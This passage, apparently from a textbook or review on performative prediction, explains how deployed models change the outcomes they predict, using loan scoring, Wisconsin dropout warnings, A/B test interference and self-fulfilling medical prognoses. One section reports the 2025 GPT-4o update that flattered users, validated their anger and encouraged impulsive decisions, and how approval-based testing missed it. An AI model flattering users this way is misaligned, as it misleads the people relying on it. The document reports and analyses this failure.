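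The researchers fitted the old model to the real incomes. Before fitting the new model, they randomly shuffled the incomes among the records so that its predictions would be very different from the old model's. They then trained two learners on data from the old deployment, one with the recorded prediction as a feature and one without, and tested both on data from the new deployment. They repeated the experiment 10 times.

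When the old model was linear and deterministic, a learner given its recorded predictions as a feature did worse than one without them. It learned to predict the outcome from them alone, as y = (1 + α)ŷ. This fitted the old data well but failed, even when α was small, once the new model's nearly meaningless predictions replaced the old ones. The error of the learner without the predictions was lower, although it grew with α.

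The researchers then tried three changes to the old model, one for each method of identification. They added noise to its predictions, gave it squares and products of the features, or rounded its predictions to four possible values. In each case, the learner that used the recorded predictions did as well as one trained directly on data from the new deployment. The error of the learner that did not use them still grew with α.

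Further runs with α at 0.5 tested how much of each condition was needed. With about 200,000 records, even a small amount of noise was enough. When a neural network with three hidden units generated the direct part of the outcome, recording the predictions helped once the deployed network was larger than that one. With only 5,000 records, the learner's errors grew larger and more variable the more the new model differed from the old one. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore recommend changing a model in small steps instead of relying on predictions about a very different one.

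The simulated people responded exactly as the theory assumes, so the experiment shows that learning works when the theory's conditions hold, but not whether real people meet those conditions. The researchers also tried a learner that wrongly assumed a linear relation. Recording the predictions still helped for most strengths of influence, but it slightly reduced accuracy when the predictions had very little influence.

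### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. The system used more than 40 features to predict each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used the system's cut-offs to estimate whether its warnings helped.

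The system put a margin of about 0.03 on either side of each student's predicted chance. It labelled students high risk if the whole range was below 0.785, low risk if the whole range was above 0.785, and moderate risk otherwise. The department recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first. A student whose range ends at 0.784 is almost the same as one whose range ends at 0.786, but only the first gets the high-risk label. If the extra attention works, students whose range ends just below 0.785 should graduate more often than students whose range ends just above it.

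The data covered about 215,000 eighth-grade students in four yearly cohorts. But the main comparison could use only the 1,888 within 0.01 of the line in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year. Among these students, changing the label from moderate to high risk raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. Changing it from low to moderate raised the rate by an estimated 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1, based on 2,746 students.

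An effect of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect or slight harm. The researchers found no sign that students clustered on one side of the line, and students on the two sides had similar attendance and backgrounds. However, the estimate rose to 5.7 points when the researchers halved the maximum distance allowed from the line and fell to 2.4 points when they doubled it, and both intervals included zero.

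They also tried predicting from predictions. The department retrained its models each year on the five most recent cohorts with known outcomes, so similar students could receive different scores in different years. If the scores affected graduation, adding them to the other features should have improved predictions of it. Adding them made almost no difference, with a squared loss of 0.052 either way. This could mean that the warnings had no effect, or that the models changed too little from year to year for the test to detect an effect.

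Farina and Perdomo cite this study as evidence that the chance of graduating jumps at the cut-off. That claim is too strong, because although the study's best estimate is a jump, its 95% interval includes zero.

The system's scores also show why an analyst shouldn't simply compare forecasts with outcomes. The scores were consistently too low. For example, White students with a predicted chance of graduating of about 35% graduated about 80% of the time. A successful warning system would produce a gap in this direction, because students who get help do better than predicted. But a 45-point gap is far larger than any effect the study found plausible near the cut-offs, so most of it is probably ordinary miscalibration.

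Even a precise estimate would have applied only to students near the cutoff and to whatever their schools did for them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the department gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and nobody systematically recorded what the schools did. Another state could adopt the same model and get a different effect if its schools responded differently.

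Sometimes a deployer can choose between two models without knowing their effects. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues compared a model that used all the features with one that used only facts about schools and districts. Of the 11% of students each model rated most at risk, 61% of the full model's group graduated, compared with 68% of the simpler model's group. They argue that if help raises every student's chance of graduating by the same amount, up to 12 percentage points, it would produce as many extra graduates in one group as in the other, because both have enough room for improvement. The simpler model would then be just as useful, although its predictions are less accurate. But the two groups differ in attendance and test scores, and the old data can't confirm that help would work equally well for both.

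### If the influence is weak

A critic could reply that most models have little influence on the people they describe, so validation is nearly right. A bound makes this precise:

|PR(θ) − Risk(θ, D(φ))| ≤ Lε‖θ − φ‖

L is again the highest rate at which the loss can change with the data. The reasoning is the same as in the proof that bounds the distance between stable and optimal models. If either the sensitivity or the change in the model is small, the gap is small too. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the upper half of this bound to put an upper limit on the loss of models that nobody has deployed yet.

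The reply is correct for many models. But a small gap can still affect the choice between models, because the candidates often have similar losses. For the coin, L = 2 and φ = 0, so the bound is 2εθ. With ε at 0.2, the optimal model's loss after deployment could be up to 0.133 higher or lower than in validation. The difference between the ordinary and optimal models in validation is only 0.018. For the bound to guarantee that validation ranks these two models correctly, ε would have to be below about 0.017. (The ranking is in fact correct for any ε below 0.125, so the bound is very cautious.)

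The larger problem is that the bank needs to know ε, which it can't learn from its old records. The bound is most useful when someone has measured ε another way, or when the bank changes its model so little that even a large ε would hardly matter.

### What learning theory has to assume

Statistical learning theory studies when a model that does well on a sample will also do well on new cases. Recent work extends this theory to performative prediction, and some of the results seem to show that data from before deployment are enough.

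Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, study classifiers that predict one of two outcomes. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that with enough data, a learner should have a high probability of finding a classifier close to the best in its family. In their main setting, the classifier's prediction changes the chance of the outcome according to a linear formula that the learner knows. They prove that in this setting, any family of classifiers that is learnable in the ordinary sense is also learnable under performativity, using only data from before deployment.

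The method corrects the old data for the known response. Suppose a classifier predicts that a disease will progress in 100 patients, and in the old data it progressed in 60 of them. Validation gives an error rate of 40%. Now suppose that stress from a bad prognosis changes a patient's chance of progression from p to (1 − a)p + a. If a = 0.2, the chance rises from 60% to 68%, and the error rate after deployment will be 32%. The hospital can work this out without telling a single patient. (The lower error rate is bad news for the patients, of course.)

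But if the hospital knows only that a is between 0 and 0.4, the error rate could be anything from 24% to 40%. Kirev and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their formula has four coefficients, each known only to lie within some range, and w is the sum of the widths of these ranges. As the sample grows, their method's error rate comes within 2w of the lowest possible, or within w if the method uses the middle of each range. As in the identification argument, no method can remove this dependence on w. For any learning algorithm, there is a case in which it has at least a 50% chance of choosing a classifier whose error rate is at least w/4 above the lowest possible, however large the sample is.

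The positive result extends to responses that also change people's features, under further conditions. Deployment must not produce kinds of cases that never occurred before, and there must be a limit to how much more common it makes any kind of case. The change must also depend only on the classifier's predictions, in a way that the learner knows. A bank could hardly know all this about its applicants before scoring them.

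Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, assume only that small changes in the model or the data have limited effects on the data that follow. This is a much weaker assumption than a known formula for the response. In one example, a navigation company tests a new model on drivers in San Francisco to predict how well it will do across the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the test drivers behave in ways that make the forecasts come true, while the other drivers make them fail. The test results would then be excellent even though the model would do badly across the Bay Area.

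Their bounds limit how bad this can be, using the sample size and the share of sampled drivers who changed their route because of the forecasts. Rodemann and colleagues find a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it. They illustrate this with German employment records, in a setting where job centres offer training to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment. The more people the centres assign to training, the weaker the guarantee that findings from a sample will hold for the population.

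Even with these results, validation on old data isn't enough, because the company has to deploy the model to some drivers before it can observe their response. It also has to know which drivers changed their route because of the forecast, which requires knowing what they would have done without it. Finally, the company would be using the response in San Francisco to estimate the response everywhere else, but drivers may respond differently when everyone around them sees the same forecast.

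## Why a small trial can miss effects at full scale

A randomized trial seems to solve the problem of unidentified effects. The bank could score a random tenth of its applicants with the new model and the rest with the old one, then compare their defaults. Technology firms constantly run such trials, called A/B tests. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) lists them among the ways a firm can choose a model by its loss after deployment instead of its loss on old data.

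To generalize from a tenth of the applicants to all of them, the bank must also assume that one person's outcome does not depend on which model other people get. Statisticians call such dependence interference. For example, a shopkeeper who gets a cheaper loan under the new model may cut prices and push a competitor on the old terms into default. The bank's assumption, usually called the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), also rules out "hidden treatments", meaning that everyone in the treated group must get what people would get at full scale.

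### The exposure share

The distribution map D(θ) describes the data when everyone gets the model θ. A trial needs a second quantity, the exposure share s, which is the fraction of people who get the new model while the rest keep the old model φ. The data are then a mixture:

D(θ, s) = s · D_new(θ, s) + (1 − s) · D_old(θ, s)

D_new is the distribution for people with the new model, and D_old is the distribution for the others. At s = 1 the mixture is D(θ), and at s = 0 it is D(φ). The bank wants to know how outcomes differ between these two cases, which *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls the global treatment effect. But a trial on a tenth of applicants compares D_new(θ, 0.1) with D_old(θ, 0.1). Without interference, neither distribution depends on s, so the two comparisons agree. With interference, a trial can measure outcomes at s = 0.1 exactly and still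 be wrong about the effect of giving everyone the new model.

Suppose 1,000 drivers commute on a main road that takes 30 minutes however many people use it. A side road takes 15 + 0.02n minutes with n drivers, and nobody uses it yet. A navigation service starts sending some of the drivers down the side road.

| Drivers sent | Side road takes | Saved per driver sent | Saved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
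| 10 | 15.2 min | 14.8 min | 148 min |
| 375 | 22.5 min | 7.5 min | 2,812.5 min |
| 500 | 25 min | 5 min | 2,500 min |
| 750 | 30 min | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 35 min | −5 min | −5,000 min |

In a trial with 10 drivers, each saves nearly 15 minutes, but sending everyone makes each driver's trip 5 minutes longer. Repeating the trial on 100 days would not help, because the 1,000 observations would only give a very precise estimate of the 14.8-minute saving. Even a trial on half of the drivers wrongly suggests that sending everyone would save time.

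The trial also makes the forecast look much more accurate than it would be at full scale. If the service predicts 15 minutes for the empty side road, its squared loss is 0.04 when 10 drivers respond and 400 when all drivers do.

Drivers on this road delay only each other, so those who stay on the main road lose nothing. In a market, people outside the treated group can also lose.

### Competition for jobs

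A person who gets help finding work may take a job that someone else would have had. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) measured this effect in France, where the government paid private agencies to give intensive counselling to unemployed graduates under 30. The programme did not use a predictive model, but an employment office might use one to decide who is offered such counselling.

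The researchers randomized twice. They sorted 235 local employment areas into groups of five similar ones. Within each group, they randomly assigned one area to each share of eligible job seekers who would be offered counselling (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%). They then chose at random which job seekers in each area would get the offer. The areas without counselling show what happens at s = 0, which an ordinary trial never measures.

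The main results cover 11,806 people who were not working at the start. After eight months, people offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job (a permanent contract or one of more than six months) than people in the same areas without an offer. In an ordinary trial, that difference would have been the reported benefit. But the people without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than similar people in areas with no counselling, so most of the apparent benefit came from harm to the comparison group. Compared with people in the areas without counselling, those with an offer were only about 0.4 points more likely to have a stable job, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

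The evidence for that harm is only suggestive. The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10% level, and the displacement appears mainly among men, which the researchers could not explain. They also expected the loss to grow with the share of people offered counselling, but they did not detect this, and their design had little power to do so. Eligible graduates made up just 19% of young job seekers, so raising the share of graduates offered counselling from 25% to 75% raised the share of all young job seekers with an offer by only 9.5 points. Only 35% of those with an offer enrolled.

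Differences between labour markets also support the displacement account. In the researchers' model, counselling helps some people search more effectively, and the loss to everyone else depends on how many extra jobs employers create in response. If the number of jobs is fixed, every job gained through counselling is one that someone else doesn't get. The model predicts more displacement where jobs are scarce, and the researchers found significant displacement in the weakest markets and none elsewhere. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials of social policies, puts the loss at 7.7 points in the most competitive job markets.

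Earlier studies cited by Crépon and colleagues disagree. An evaluation of a British programme for young unemployed people found no significant effect on people outside it, while a Danish study found hints of substantial harm to them. Displacement should matter less where the outcome is not scarce. One Wisconsin student's graduation does not prevent another's, so a trial of dropout warnings would have this problem only if students competed for staff time.

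### Shared training data

An A/B test can go wrong even when users don't directly affect each other. Recommendation systems retrain on recent data from their users, and in an ordinary test both algorithms learn from the same pool of data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this error "symbiosis bias" in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*.

Suppose a video service recommends only proven videos and tests a new algorithm that also recommends untested ones. The untested videos reduce viewing by one minute a day for each user who gets them. But the service learns from those users which new videos are good, which would add four minutes a day to everyone's viewing if all users had the new algorithm, or two minutes if half did. Switching everyone to the new algorithm would therefore add a net three minutes. In a test on half of the users, both groups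 gain the two minutes because both algorithms train on the same data. The group with the new algorithm still watches one minute less than the other group, so the new algorithm looks worse in the test.

Brennan and colleagues derive a formula for the bias in cases like this, where data from either algorithm help both equally. The bias is the benefit of the old algorithm's data minus the benefit of the new one's, here 0 − 4 = −4 minutes. The bias can also be positive, making a new algorithm look better than it is, when that algorithm relies on data the old one gathered by exploring. In their simulations, with 100 users and 1,000 items, the worst ordinary tests overestimated the rate at which users took up recommendations by a factor of nearly ten.

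Brennan and colleagues also looked for the bias in a real test on a recommendation service with millions of users. The service gave each country either the old algorithm or a new one that boosted recently published content. Among countries with the old algorithm, engagement with recent content was higher where users' tastes overlapped more with those of users in countries with the new one. This is what one would expect if training data leaked from one group to the other. But it is a correlation across countries, and they do not present it as rigorous proof that randomizing by country solves the problem.

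Pooled data can also change which model a trial is testing. Take the bank's coin again, with μ and ε both 0.2. Suppose the bank keeps retraining its new model on all borrowers, although only a share s of them receive its scores and the rest get a neutral score. The pooled data then reflect an influence of εs instead of ε, and retraining settles at

θ = μ/(1 − εs)

This is 0.25 at s = 1, which is the stable model, and 0.204 in a 10% trial. The trial model predicts that 70.4% of applicants with poor payment records will default, but 74.1% of those who receive its scores do. The bank would see that the model understates the risk, although retraining at full scale would have produced one that is right on average. This is a hidden treatment, because "the new system" is a different model at each exposure share.

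Brennan and colleagues argue that a test should measure how an algorithm affects its own later data and suppress only the influence of one algorithm on the other. The obvious way is to train each algorithm only on data from its own users. In the video example, users of the new algorithm then gain two minutes and lose one, so the test shows a gain of one minute. This has the right sign but is a third of the true effect, because the algorithm learned from half as many users. Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, proposes keeping all the data but weighting each case by the probability that it came from one group or the other. This reduced both bias and variance in simulations, but Brennan and colleagues object that the probabilities may be hard to estimate in practice.

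### Effects that outlast the trial

Even a trial that includes everyone can mislead if it ends too early. Suppose the navigation service recommends the side road to all 1,000 drivers, but in the first week only 200 of them trust the advice. The side road takes 19 minutes, and those 200 save 11 minutes each. They tell their colleagues, and three months later all 1,000 drivers are on the side road and losing 5 minutes each. A one-week trial would measure only the effect of 200 drivers following the advice, even though all 1,000 received it.

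The French study shows how much the length of a trial can matter. The researchers surveyed people after 8, 12, 16 and 20 months, and the advantage they found at eight months had disappeared by twelve. Part of the reason may be that the government paid the agencies a large part of their fee only if a client found a job within six months. Supporters of such programmes argue that a first job helps people get later ones. A trial that stopped at eight months would have provided no evidence against this argument, but the researchers found no sign of a lasting benefit in the later surveys.

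The harm to outsiders can also shrink over time. Crépon and colleagues note that displacement may be worst in the short run, before employers adjust the number of vacancies. If so, a short trial could overstate both the benefit to participants and the harm to outsiders.

A trial of a credit score might need to run for years, because applicants adapt slowly and a five-year loan can fail in its fifth year. A trend in the monthly results suggests that people are still adapting, but flat results are only weak evidence that they have finished, because they may not have started.

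### Randomizing whole populations

If drivers slow down others in their own town but not drivers elsewhere, the service can randomize by town, which statisticians call cluster randomization. It sends every driver down the side road in some towns and none in the others. Each town then has an exposure share of 1 or 0, and comparing the two groups gives the effect at full scale.

Randomizing by cluster instead of by individual reduces precision. A thousand drivers on one congested road all lose the same 5 minutes, so they are closer to one observation than to a thousand. Brennan and colleagues got wider confidence intervals when they used clusters in their simulations, and the French researchers found only marginally significant displacement even with 235 areas.

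The clusters also have to be separate. In France, 17% of the eligible young people who found a job had to move to get it. The researchers accepted this as a small spillover between clusters and checked that their results held without the region around Lille, where areas with and without counselling adjoin. Spillovers can be much larger on the internet. If a quarter of what improves a user's video recommendations comes from users in other clusters, the cluster trial shows a gain of two minutes instead of three.

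Varying the share, as the French study did, gives more information than a single trial. On the side road, one trial at 1% and another at 50% would show savings of 14.8 and 5 minutes. A straight line through those two points correctly gives a loss of 5 minutes at 100%, but the straight line is an assumption. If the side road crossed a bridge that jammed above 600 drivers, neither trial would reveal it. The French study avoided this extrapolation by including areas where everyone eligible got an offer.

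When there is only one town, the service can use a switchback design, sending everyone down the side road on some randomly chosen days and nobody on the others. This suits traffic because each day's congestion clears overnight. Lending is a poor fit, since a borrower whose interest rate the new model set in March is still repaying at that rate when the bank switches back in April. A recommendation algorithm likewise keeps what it learned during the "on" periods. Brennan and colleagues add that switching puts a lot of traffic into the experiment at once, which makes the design unattractive to a service like the one they studied.

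All of these designs need several populations or periods that do not affect each other. A global video service can randomize at most a couple of hundred countries, which vary greatly in size and whose people watch many of the same videos. The effect of a published election forecast is even harder to test, because the electorate is a single population, any voter can read the forecast, and the election happens once. The forecaster has to compare different elections or rely on a theory of how voters respond, and either approach requires the kind of assumption that randomization is meant to avoid.

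### A trial that measured the wrong thing

Small trials also miss faults unrelated to scale. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company evaluated the update. Offline tests, which check a model's answers before release, generally looked good. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version, based on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.

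On this account, the main problem was the loss function, not interference. The trial measured approval, and people often approve of flattery. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, so the trial partly measured whether training had succeeded. The share of users exposed hardly affected the relevant data, because a flattering answer is flattering whether ten people or ten million get one. A trial on half of all users, with the same measures, would probably have favoured the update too.

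Slow adaptation may have played some part. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. But OpenAI recognized the fault within two days of completing the release, so it could be seen without waiting for long-run effects.

A better offline test would probably have caught the sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks included no test for it, although *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites simple tests published in 2023 and 2024. Adler, who used to lead testing work at OpenAI, writes in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company definitely should have had such a test, but also asks what it would have shown.

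OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reported offline sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o and 0.052 for its successor, gpt-5-main, a 64% fall (lower is better). In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The offline change matched the live changes in direction and rough size. But this is a single comparison, OpenAI adopted the offline test after it knew what to look for, and the system card gives no score for the GPT-4o version that OpenAI had withdrawn.

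Such scores can be fragile. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially when a user's message is a question instead of an assertion, and that the automated judges that usually do the scoring have often never been compared with human judgement. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) repeated a public test of chatbot behaviour about seven weeks after the original run. The results for GPT-4o were roughly the same, but those for GPT-5 had completely reversed. The April update increased sycophancy by a large amount, but a small increase could easily get lost in variation of that size.

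OpenAI overrode its own expert testers, so it might still have released the update despite a bad score. It has since committed to blocking releases based on such evidence, even when A/B tests look good.

An offline test sends a model a fixed set of messages. It can detect flattery, which is visible in a single reply, but it cannot show how people will write to the model after six months of being flattered, or how much they will rely on it by then.

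## Why a harmful model can look accurate after deployment

Once a model is in use, its owner can observe the data that results. A bank can compare this year's scores with this year's defaults, and the average loss directly estimates the performative risk, PR(θ). Validation on old records can't provide this estimate because those records don't reflect the model's effects. But monitoring covers only the deployed model, so it can't show whether another model would have had a lower loss, or whether borrowers are better off than they would have been without any model.

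### Forecasts that match the outcomes they cause

Deployed forecasts are commonly checked for calibration. Forecasts are calibrated if the event happens in 30% of the cases given a 30% chance, and likewise for every other probability. Errors for different groups can still cancel out. Suppose a bank gives everyone a 20% chance of default, but half are homeowners, of whom 10% default, and half are renters, of whom 30% default. The forecasts are calibrated overall but too high for homeowners and too low for renters. Multicalibration also requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection.

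Perdomo writes both requirements in one form. For every check c in a collection C,

|E[c(x, ŷ)(y − ŷ)]| ≤ τ

where ŷ is the forecast and τ is a small tolerance. A check assigns a weight to each case, such as 1 for renters and 0 for homeowners. In the example, this check gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If the only check gives every case a weight of 1, the average forecast just has to equal the average outcome. Someone who forecasts a fair coin by alternating between 0% and 100% would pass, so the guarantee is only as strong as the collection of checks.

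*From Fairness to Infinity* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2024) describes an equivalent requirement called outcome indistinguishability. Forecasts meet it if no test in the collection can reliably distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random using the forecast probabilities.

Perdomo's method finds such forecasts even when nobody knows how people will respond. It uses ideas from a harder problem called online calibration, in which an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, and the forecaster must still keep the total error on every check small. A population that reacts to forecasts is one such opponent, so an algorithm that keeps these errors small against every opponent also keeps them small for the population.

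Before each forecast, one of these algorithms, K29, computes a total for every possible figure it could publish. The total is the sum of past errors (outcome minus forecast), with more weight on those whose case and forecast resemble the current case and the figure being tested. A positive total means that similar forecasts have been too low. If the total is positive even at 100%, K29 publishes 100%, and if it is negative even at 0%, it publishes 0%. Otherwise it publishes a figure where the total is zero, so that the next error can't reinforce an existing bias. Such a figure exists because the weights change continuously with the figure being tested. Unlike the 1954 proofs, K29 therefore doesn't need the public's response to be continuous.

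After n rounds the forecaster has n forecasting rules and picks one at random for each new case. With 10 checks and a million observations, the error on every check is below about 0.012 with 95% confidence, by Perdomo's bound. For yes-or-no outcomes, Perdomo also proves that forecasts passing suitable checks are performatively stable, so no rule in the comparison class has a lower loss on the data those forecasts produce.

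### Perfect calibration and the highest loss

Perdomo then gives an example in which this is of little use. Suppose there are no features, and the chance of the event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast can match the actual chance, so the forecaster again has to choose at random, publishing 50% or 50.1% with equal probability. The event happens 51% of the time after a forecast of 50% and 49.1% of the time after a forecast of 50.1%, so the average forecast and the average outcome are both 50.05%.

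The theorem covers only checks that are continuous in the forecast. Such a check gives forecasts of 50% and 50.1% almost the same weight, so the errors of +1 and −1 percentage points nearly cancel. The remainder is 0.005 × [c(0.5) − c(0.501)], which approaches zero as the second forecast approaches 50%.

The loss is the squared error, always 0.0001 for a single forecast here, plus the uncertainty of the outcome:

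| Forecast | Resulting chance | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.010 |
| 25% | 26% | 0.193 |
| 50% or 50.1% at random | 50.05% | 0.250 |
| 75% | 74% | 0.193 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.010 |

The random forecast's performative risk is within 0.0001 of the maximum. The forecast explains none of the variance in outcomes, because its loss and the variance are both 0.25. An analyst with only these data would conclude that the event is a coin toss and that the forecaster correctly described it.

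A forecast of 0% doesn't explain any variance either, but its loss is low because publishing it removes almost all of the variance. The random forecaster has therefore failed to steer the outcome, which may or may not be a fault. If the event is a student's graduation, forecasts of 0% and 100% have the same loss, although almost nobody graduates under the first and almost everybody does under the second. Perdomo notes that the loss could be changed to reward a desired outcome, for example by setting it to −y, but it would then no longer measure accuracy.

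### Withholding treatment from patients with a poor prognosis

Doctors often use predictions to decide who gets treatment, and they sometimes withhold it from patients who are expected to do badly. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) ask whether monitoring would detect the harm this can cause. They focus on discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients and is usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve). For a model that predicts survival, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A model that ranks patients no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5.

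In their setting, a hospital has so far treated either everyone or no one. It then treats only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold. The model uses one feature with two values, and the mix of patients stays the same. They define two properties:

- A model is self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before.
- A model is harmful if some group of patients does worse than under the old policy.

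A model can provably be both harmful and self-fulfilling. It is always self-fulfilling if treatment doesn't lower the chance of the predicted outcome in either group. It is harmful if its use takes a helpful treatment away from a group or introduces a damaging one. So if every patient used to get a treatment that improves survival in both groups, a model used to withhold it from those with the worst predictions is certain to be both harmful and self-fulfilling, whatever its AUC was before deployment.

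One example is palliative radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When all of them get radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second are alive after six months. The model correctly predicts survival rates of 60% and 40%, and the hospital stops giving the second group radiotherapy. Radiotherapy makes no difference to the first group's survival, but only 20 of the second group survive without it.

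| | Everyone treated | Model deployed | Model refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Alive at six months, fast-growing | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Predicted survival, fast-growing | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Squared loss | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Twenty fewer patients are alive at six months, yet both the AUC and the squared loss have improved because the groups now differ more in survival. Other numbers can produce the same pattern. Van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated many combinations of risks and treatment effects and found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1 without any extreme treatment effect.

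A calibration check would reveal a problem here, since the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if treatment didn't change, or changed only where it had no effect on the outcome. Such a model can still be useful for treatment decisions, although they conclude that it is useless. If the hospital had instead stopped treating the slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 60% and 40%, the model would have remained calibrated, and 100 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that didn't improve their survival.

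The warning also disappears once someone refits the model. The refitted model predicts 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the hospital keeps withholding radiotherapy from them and 20% still survive. The model is now stable and calibrated in both groups.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop for ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In a hypothetical case, a model gives stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital doesn't offer ECMO to patients whose chance is below 10%. These patients then die without it, and the retrained model puts their chance at 0%. If ECMO later improved enough to save many such patients, the hospital's records would not show this, because none of them would be receiving ECMO.

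If the original 9% was right, 91 of every 100 deaths would have happened anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a prophecy "transformative" if it changes the outcome and "operative" if it changes only how the outcome happens. A hospital can't tell from its records which of the 100 patients would otherwise have lived, so it can't learn how often its decision was a mistake.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients who received treatment despite a poor prediction. This would weaken the feedback loop, but doctors often have a reason for overriding a prediction, such as that the patient looks stronger than expected from the score. Those patients' survival could therefore overstate how much treatment would help others with poor predictions.

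### Warnings that look wrong because they worked

The opposite error is to withdraw a model that is helping. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that warns of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection, in time for doctors to give fluids and hydrocortisone. Suppose it flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 60 of those 100 would go into shock, and so would 40 of the other 900.

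| | No response to warnings | Treatment prevents 45 cases | Treatment prevents all 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cases of shock | 100 | 55 | 40 |
| Flagged patients who go into shock | 60% | 15% | 0% |
| Shock cases that the model had flagged | 60% | 27% | 0% |
| AUC of the warning | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

With a perfect treatment, the model would look worse than guessing. A useless alarm could produce the same figures as the middle column if only 15% of the flagged patients were ever going to go into shock, so the records after deployment can't show whether the alarm prevented 45 cases or none.

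The Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system adopted by hundreds of US hospitals, did badly in an independent evaluation. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to changes in medical practice, record-keeping and patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that poor results can also mean that a model is preventing the events it predicts, and accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

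Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how large the distortion could be. They took a published model based on health records and changed the records as if doctors had treated some flagged patients and prevented some of the bad outcomes. The model's measured AUC fell further the more often the simulated doctors acted and the better their treatment worked, even though the model never changed. In a separate simulation, the share of flagged patients who had the bad outcome came out about 65% too low when the probability of intervention rose by 16 percentage points.

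One proposed correction adds the prevented cases back to the observed ones. In the septic shock example, 15 of the 100 flagged patients had shock and treatment prevented 45 more cases, so the corrected share is 60%. The correction worked well in simulations by the researchers who proposed it, but it needs an estimate of how many cases treatment prevented. Unless that estimate comes from a trial, the analyst must assume that the data include everything that affects both who gets treated and who falls ill, which no test can confirm.

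Retraining a model on outcomes that treatment has changed can harm patients. If the hospital refits its model after treatment has prevented 45 cases, the refitted model will predict a 15% risk for patients with these warning signs. If doctors act only on risks above 30%, they will no longer treat these patients early, and the 45 cases will return.

Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes a 2023 simulation in which researchers at Mount Sinai and the University of Michigan tested this mechanism using 130,000 critical-care admissions at two US hospital systems. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged) after one retraining. A model for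 predicting death that was built after a kidney-injury model had been in use lost 8% to 15%, because preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths. The researchers used data from real patients but simulated the patients' responses to the models, so the figures depend on how the researchers assumed doctors would act.

The second problem arises whenever a health service replaces an old model. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* reports that when researchers were developing version 4 of SPARRA, Scotland's national model, family doctors could already see version 3's scores and might act on them. The training data for version 4 could therefore lack admissions that version 3 had helped to prevent.

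### Measuring the effect of using a model

A hospital should want to know how patients fare when doctors use the model, compared with how they would have fared without it:

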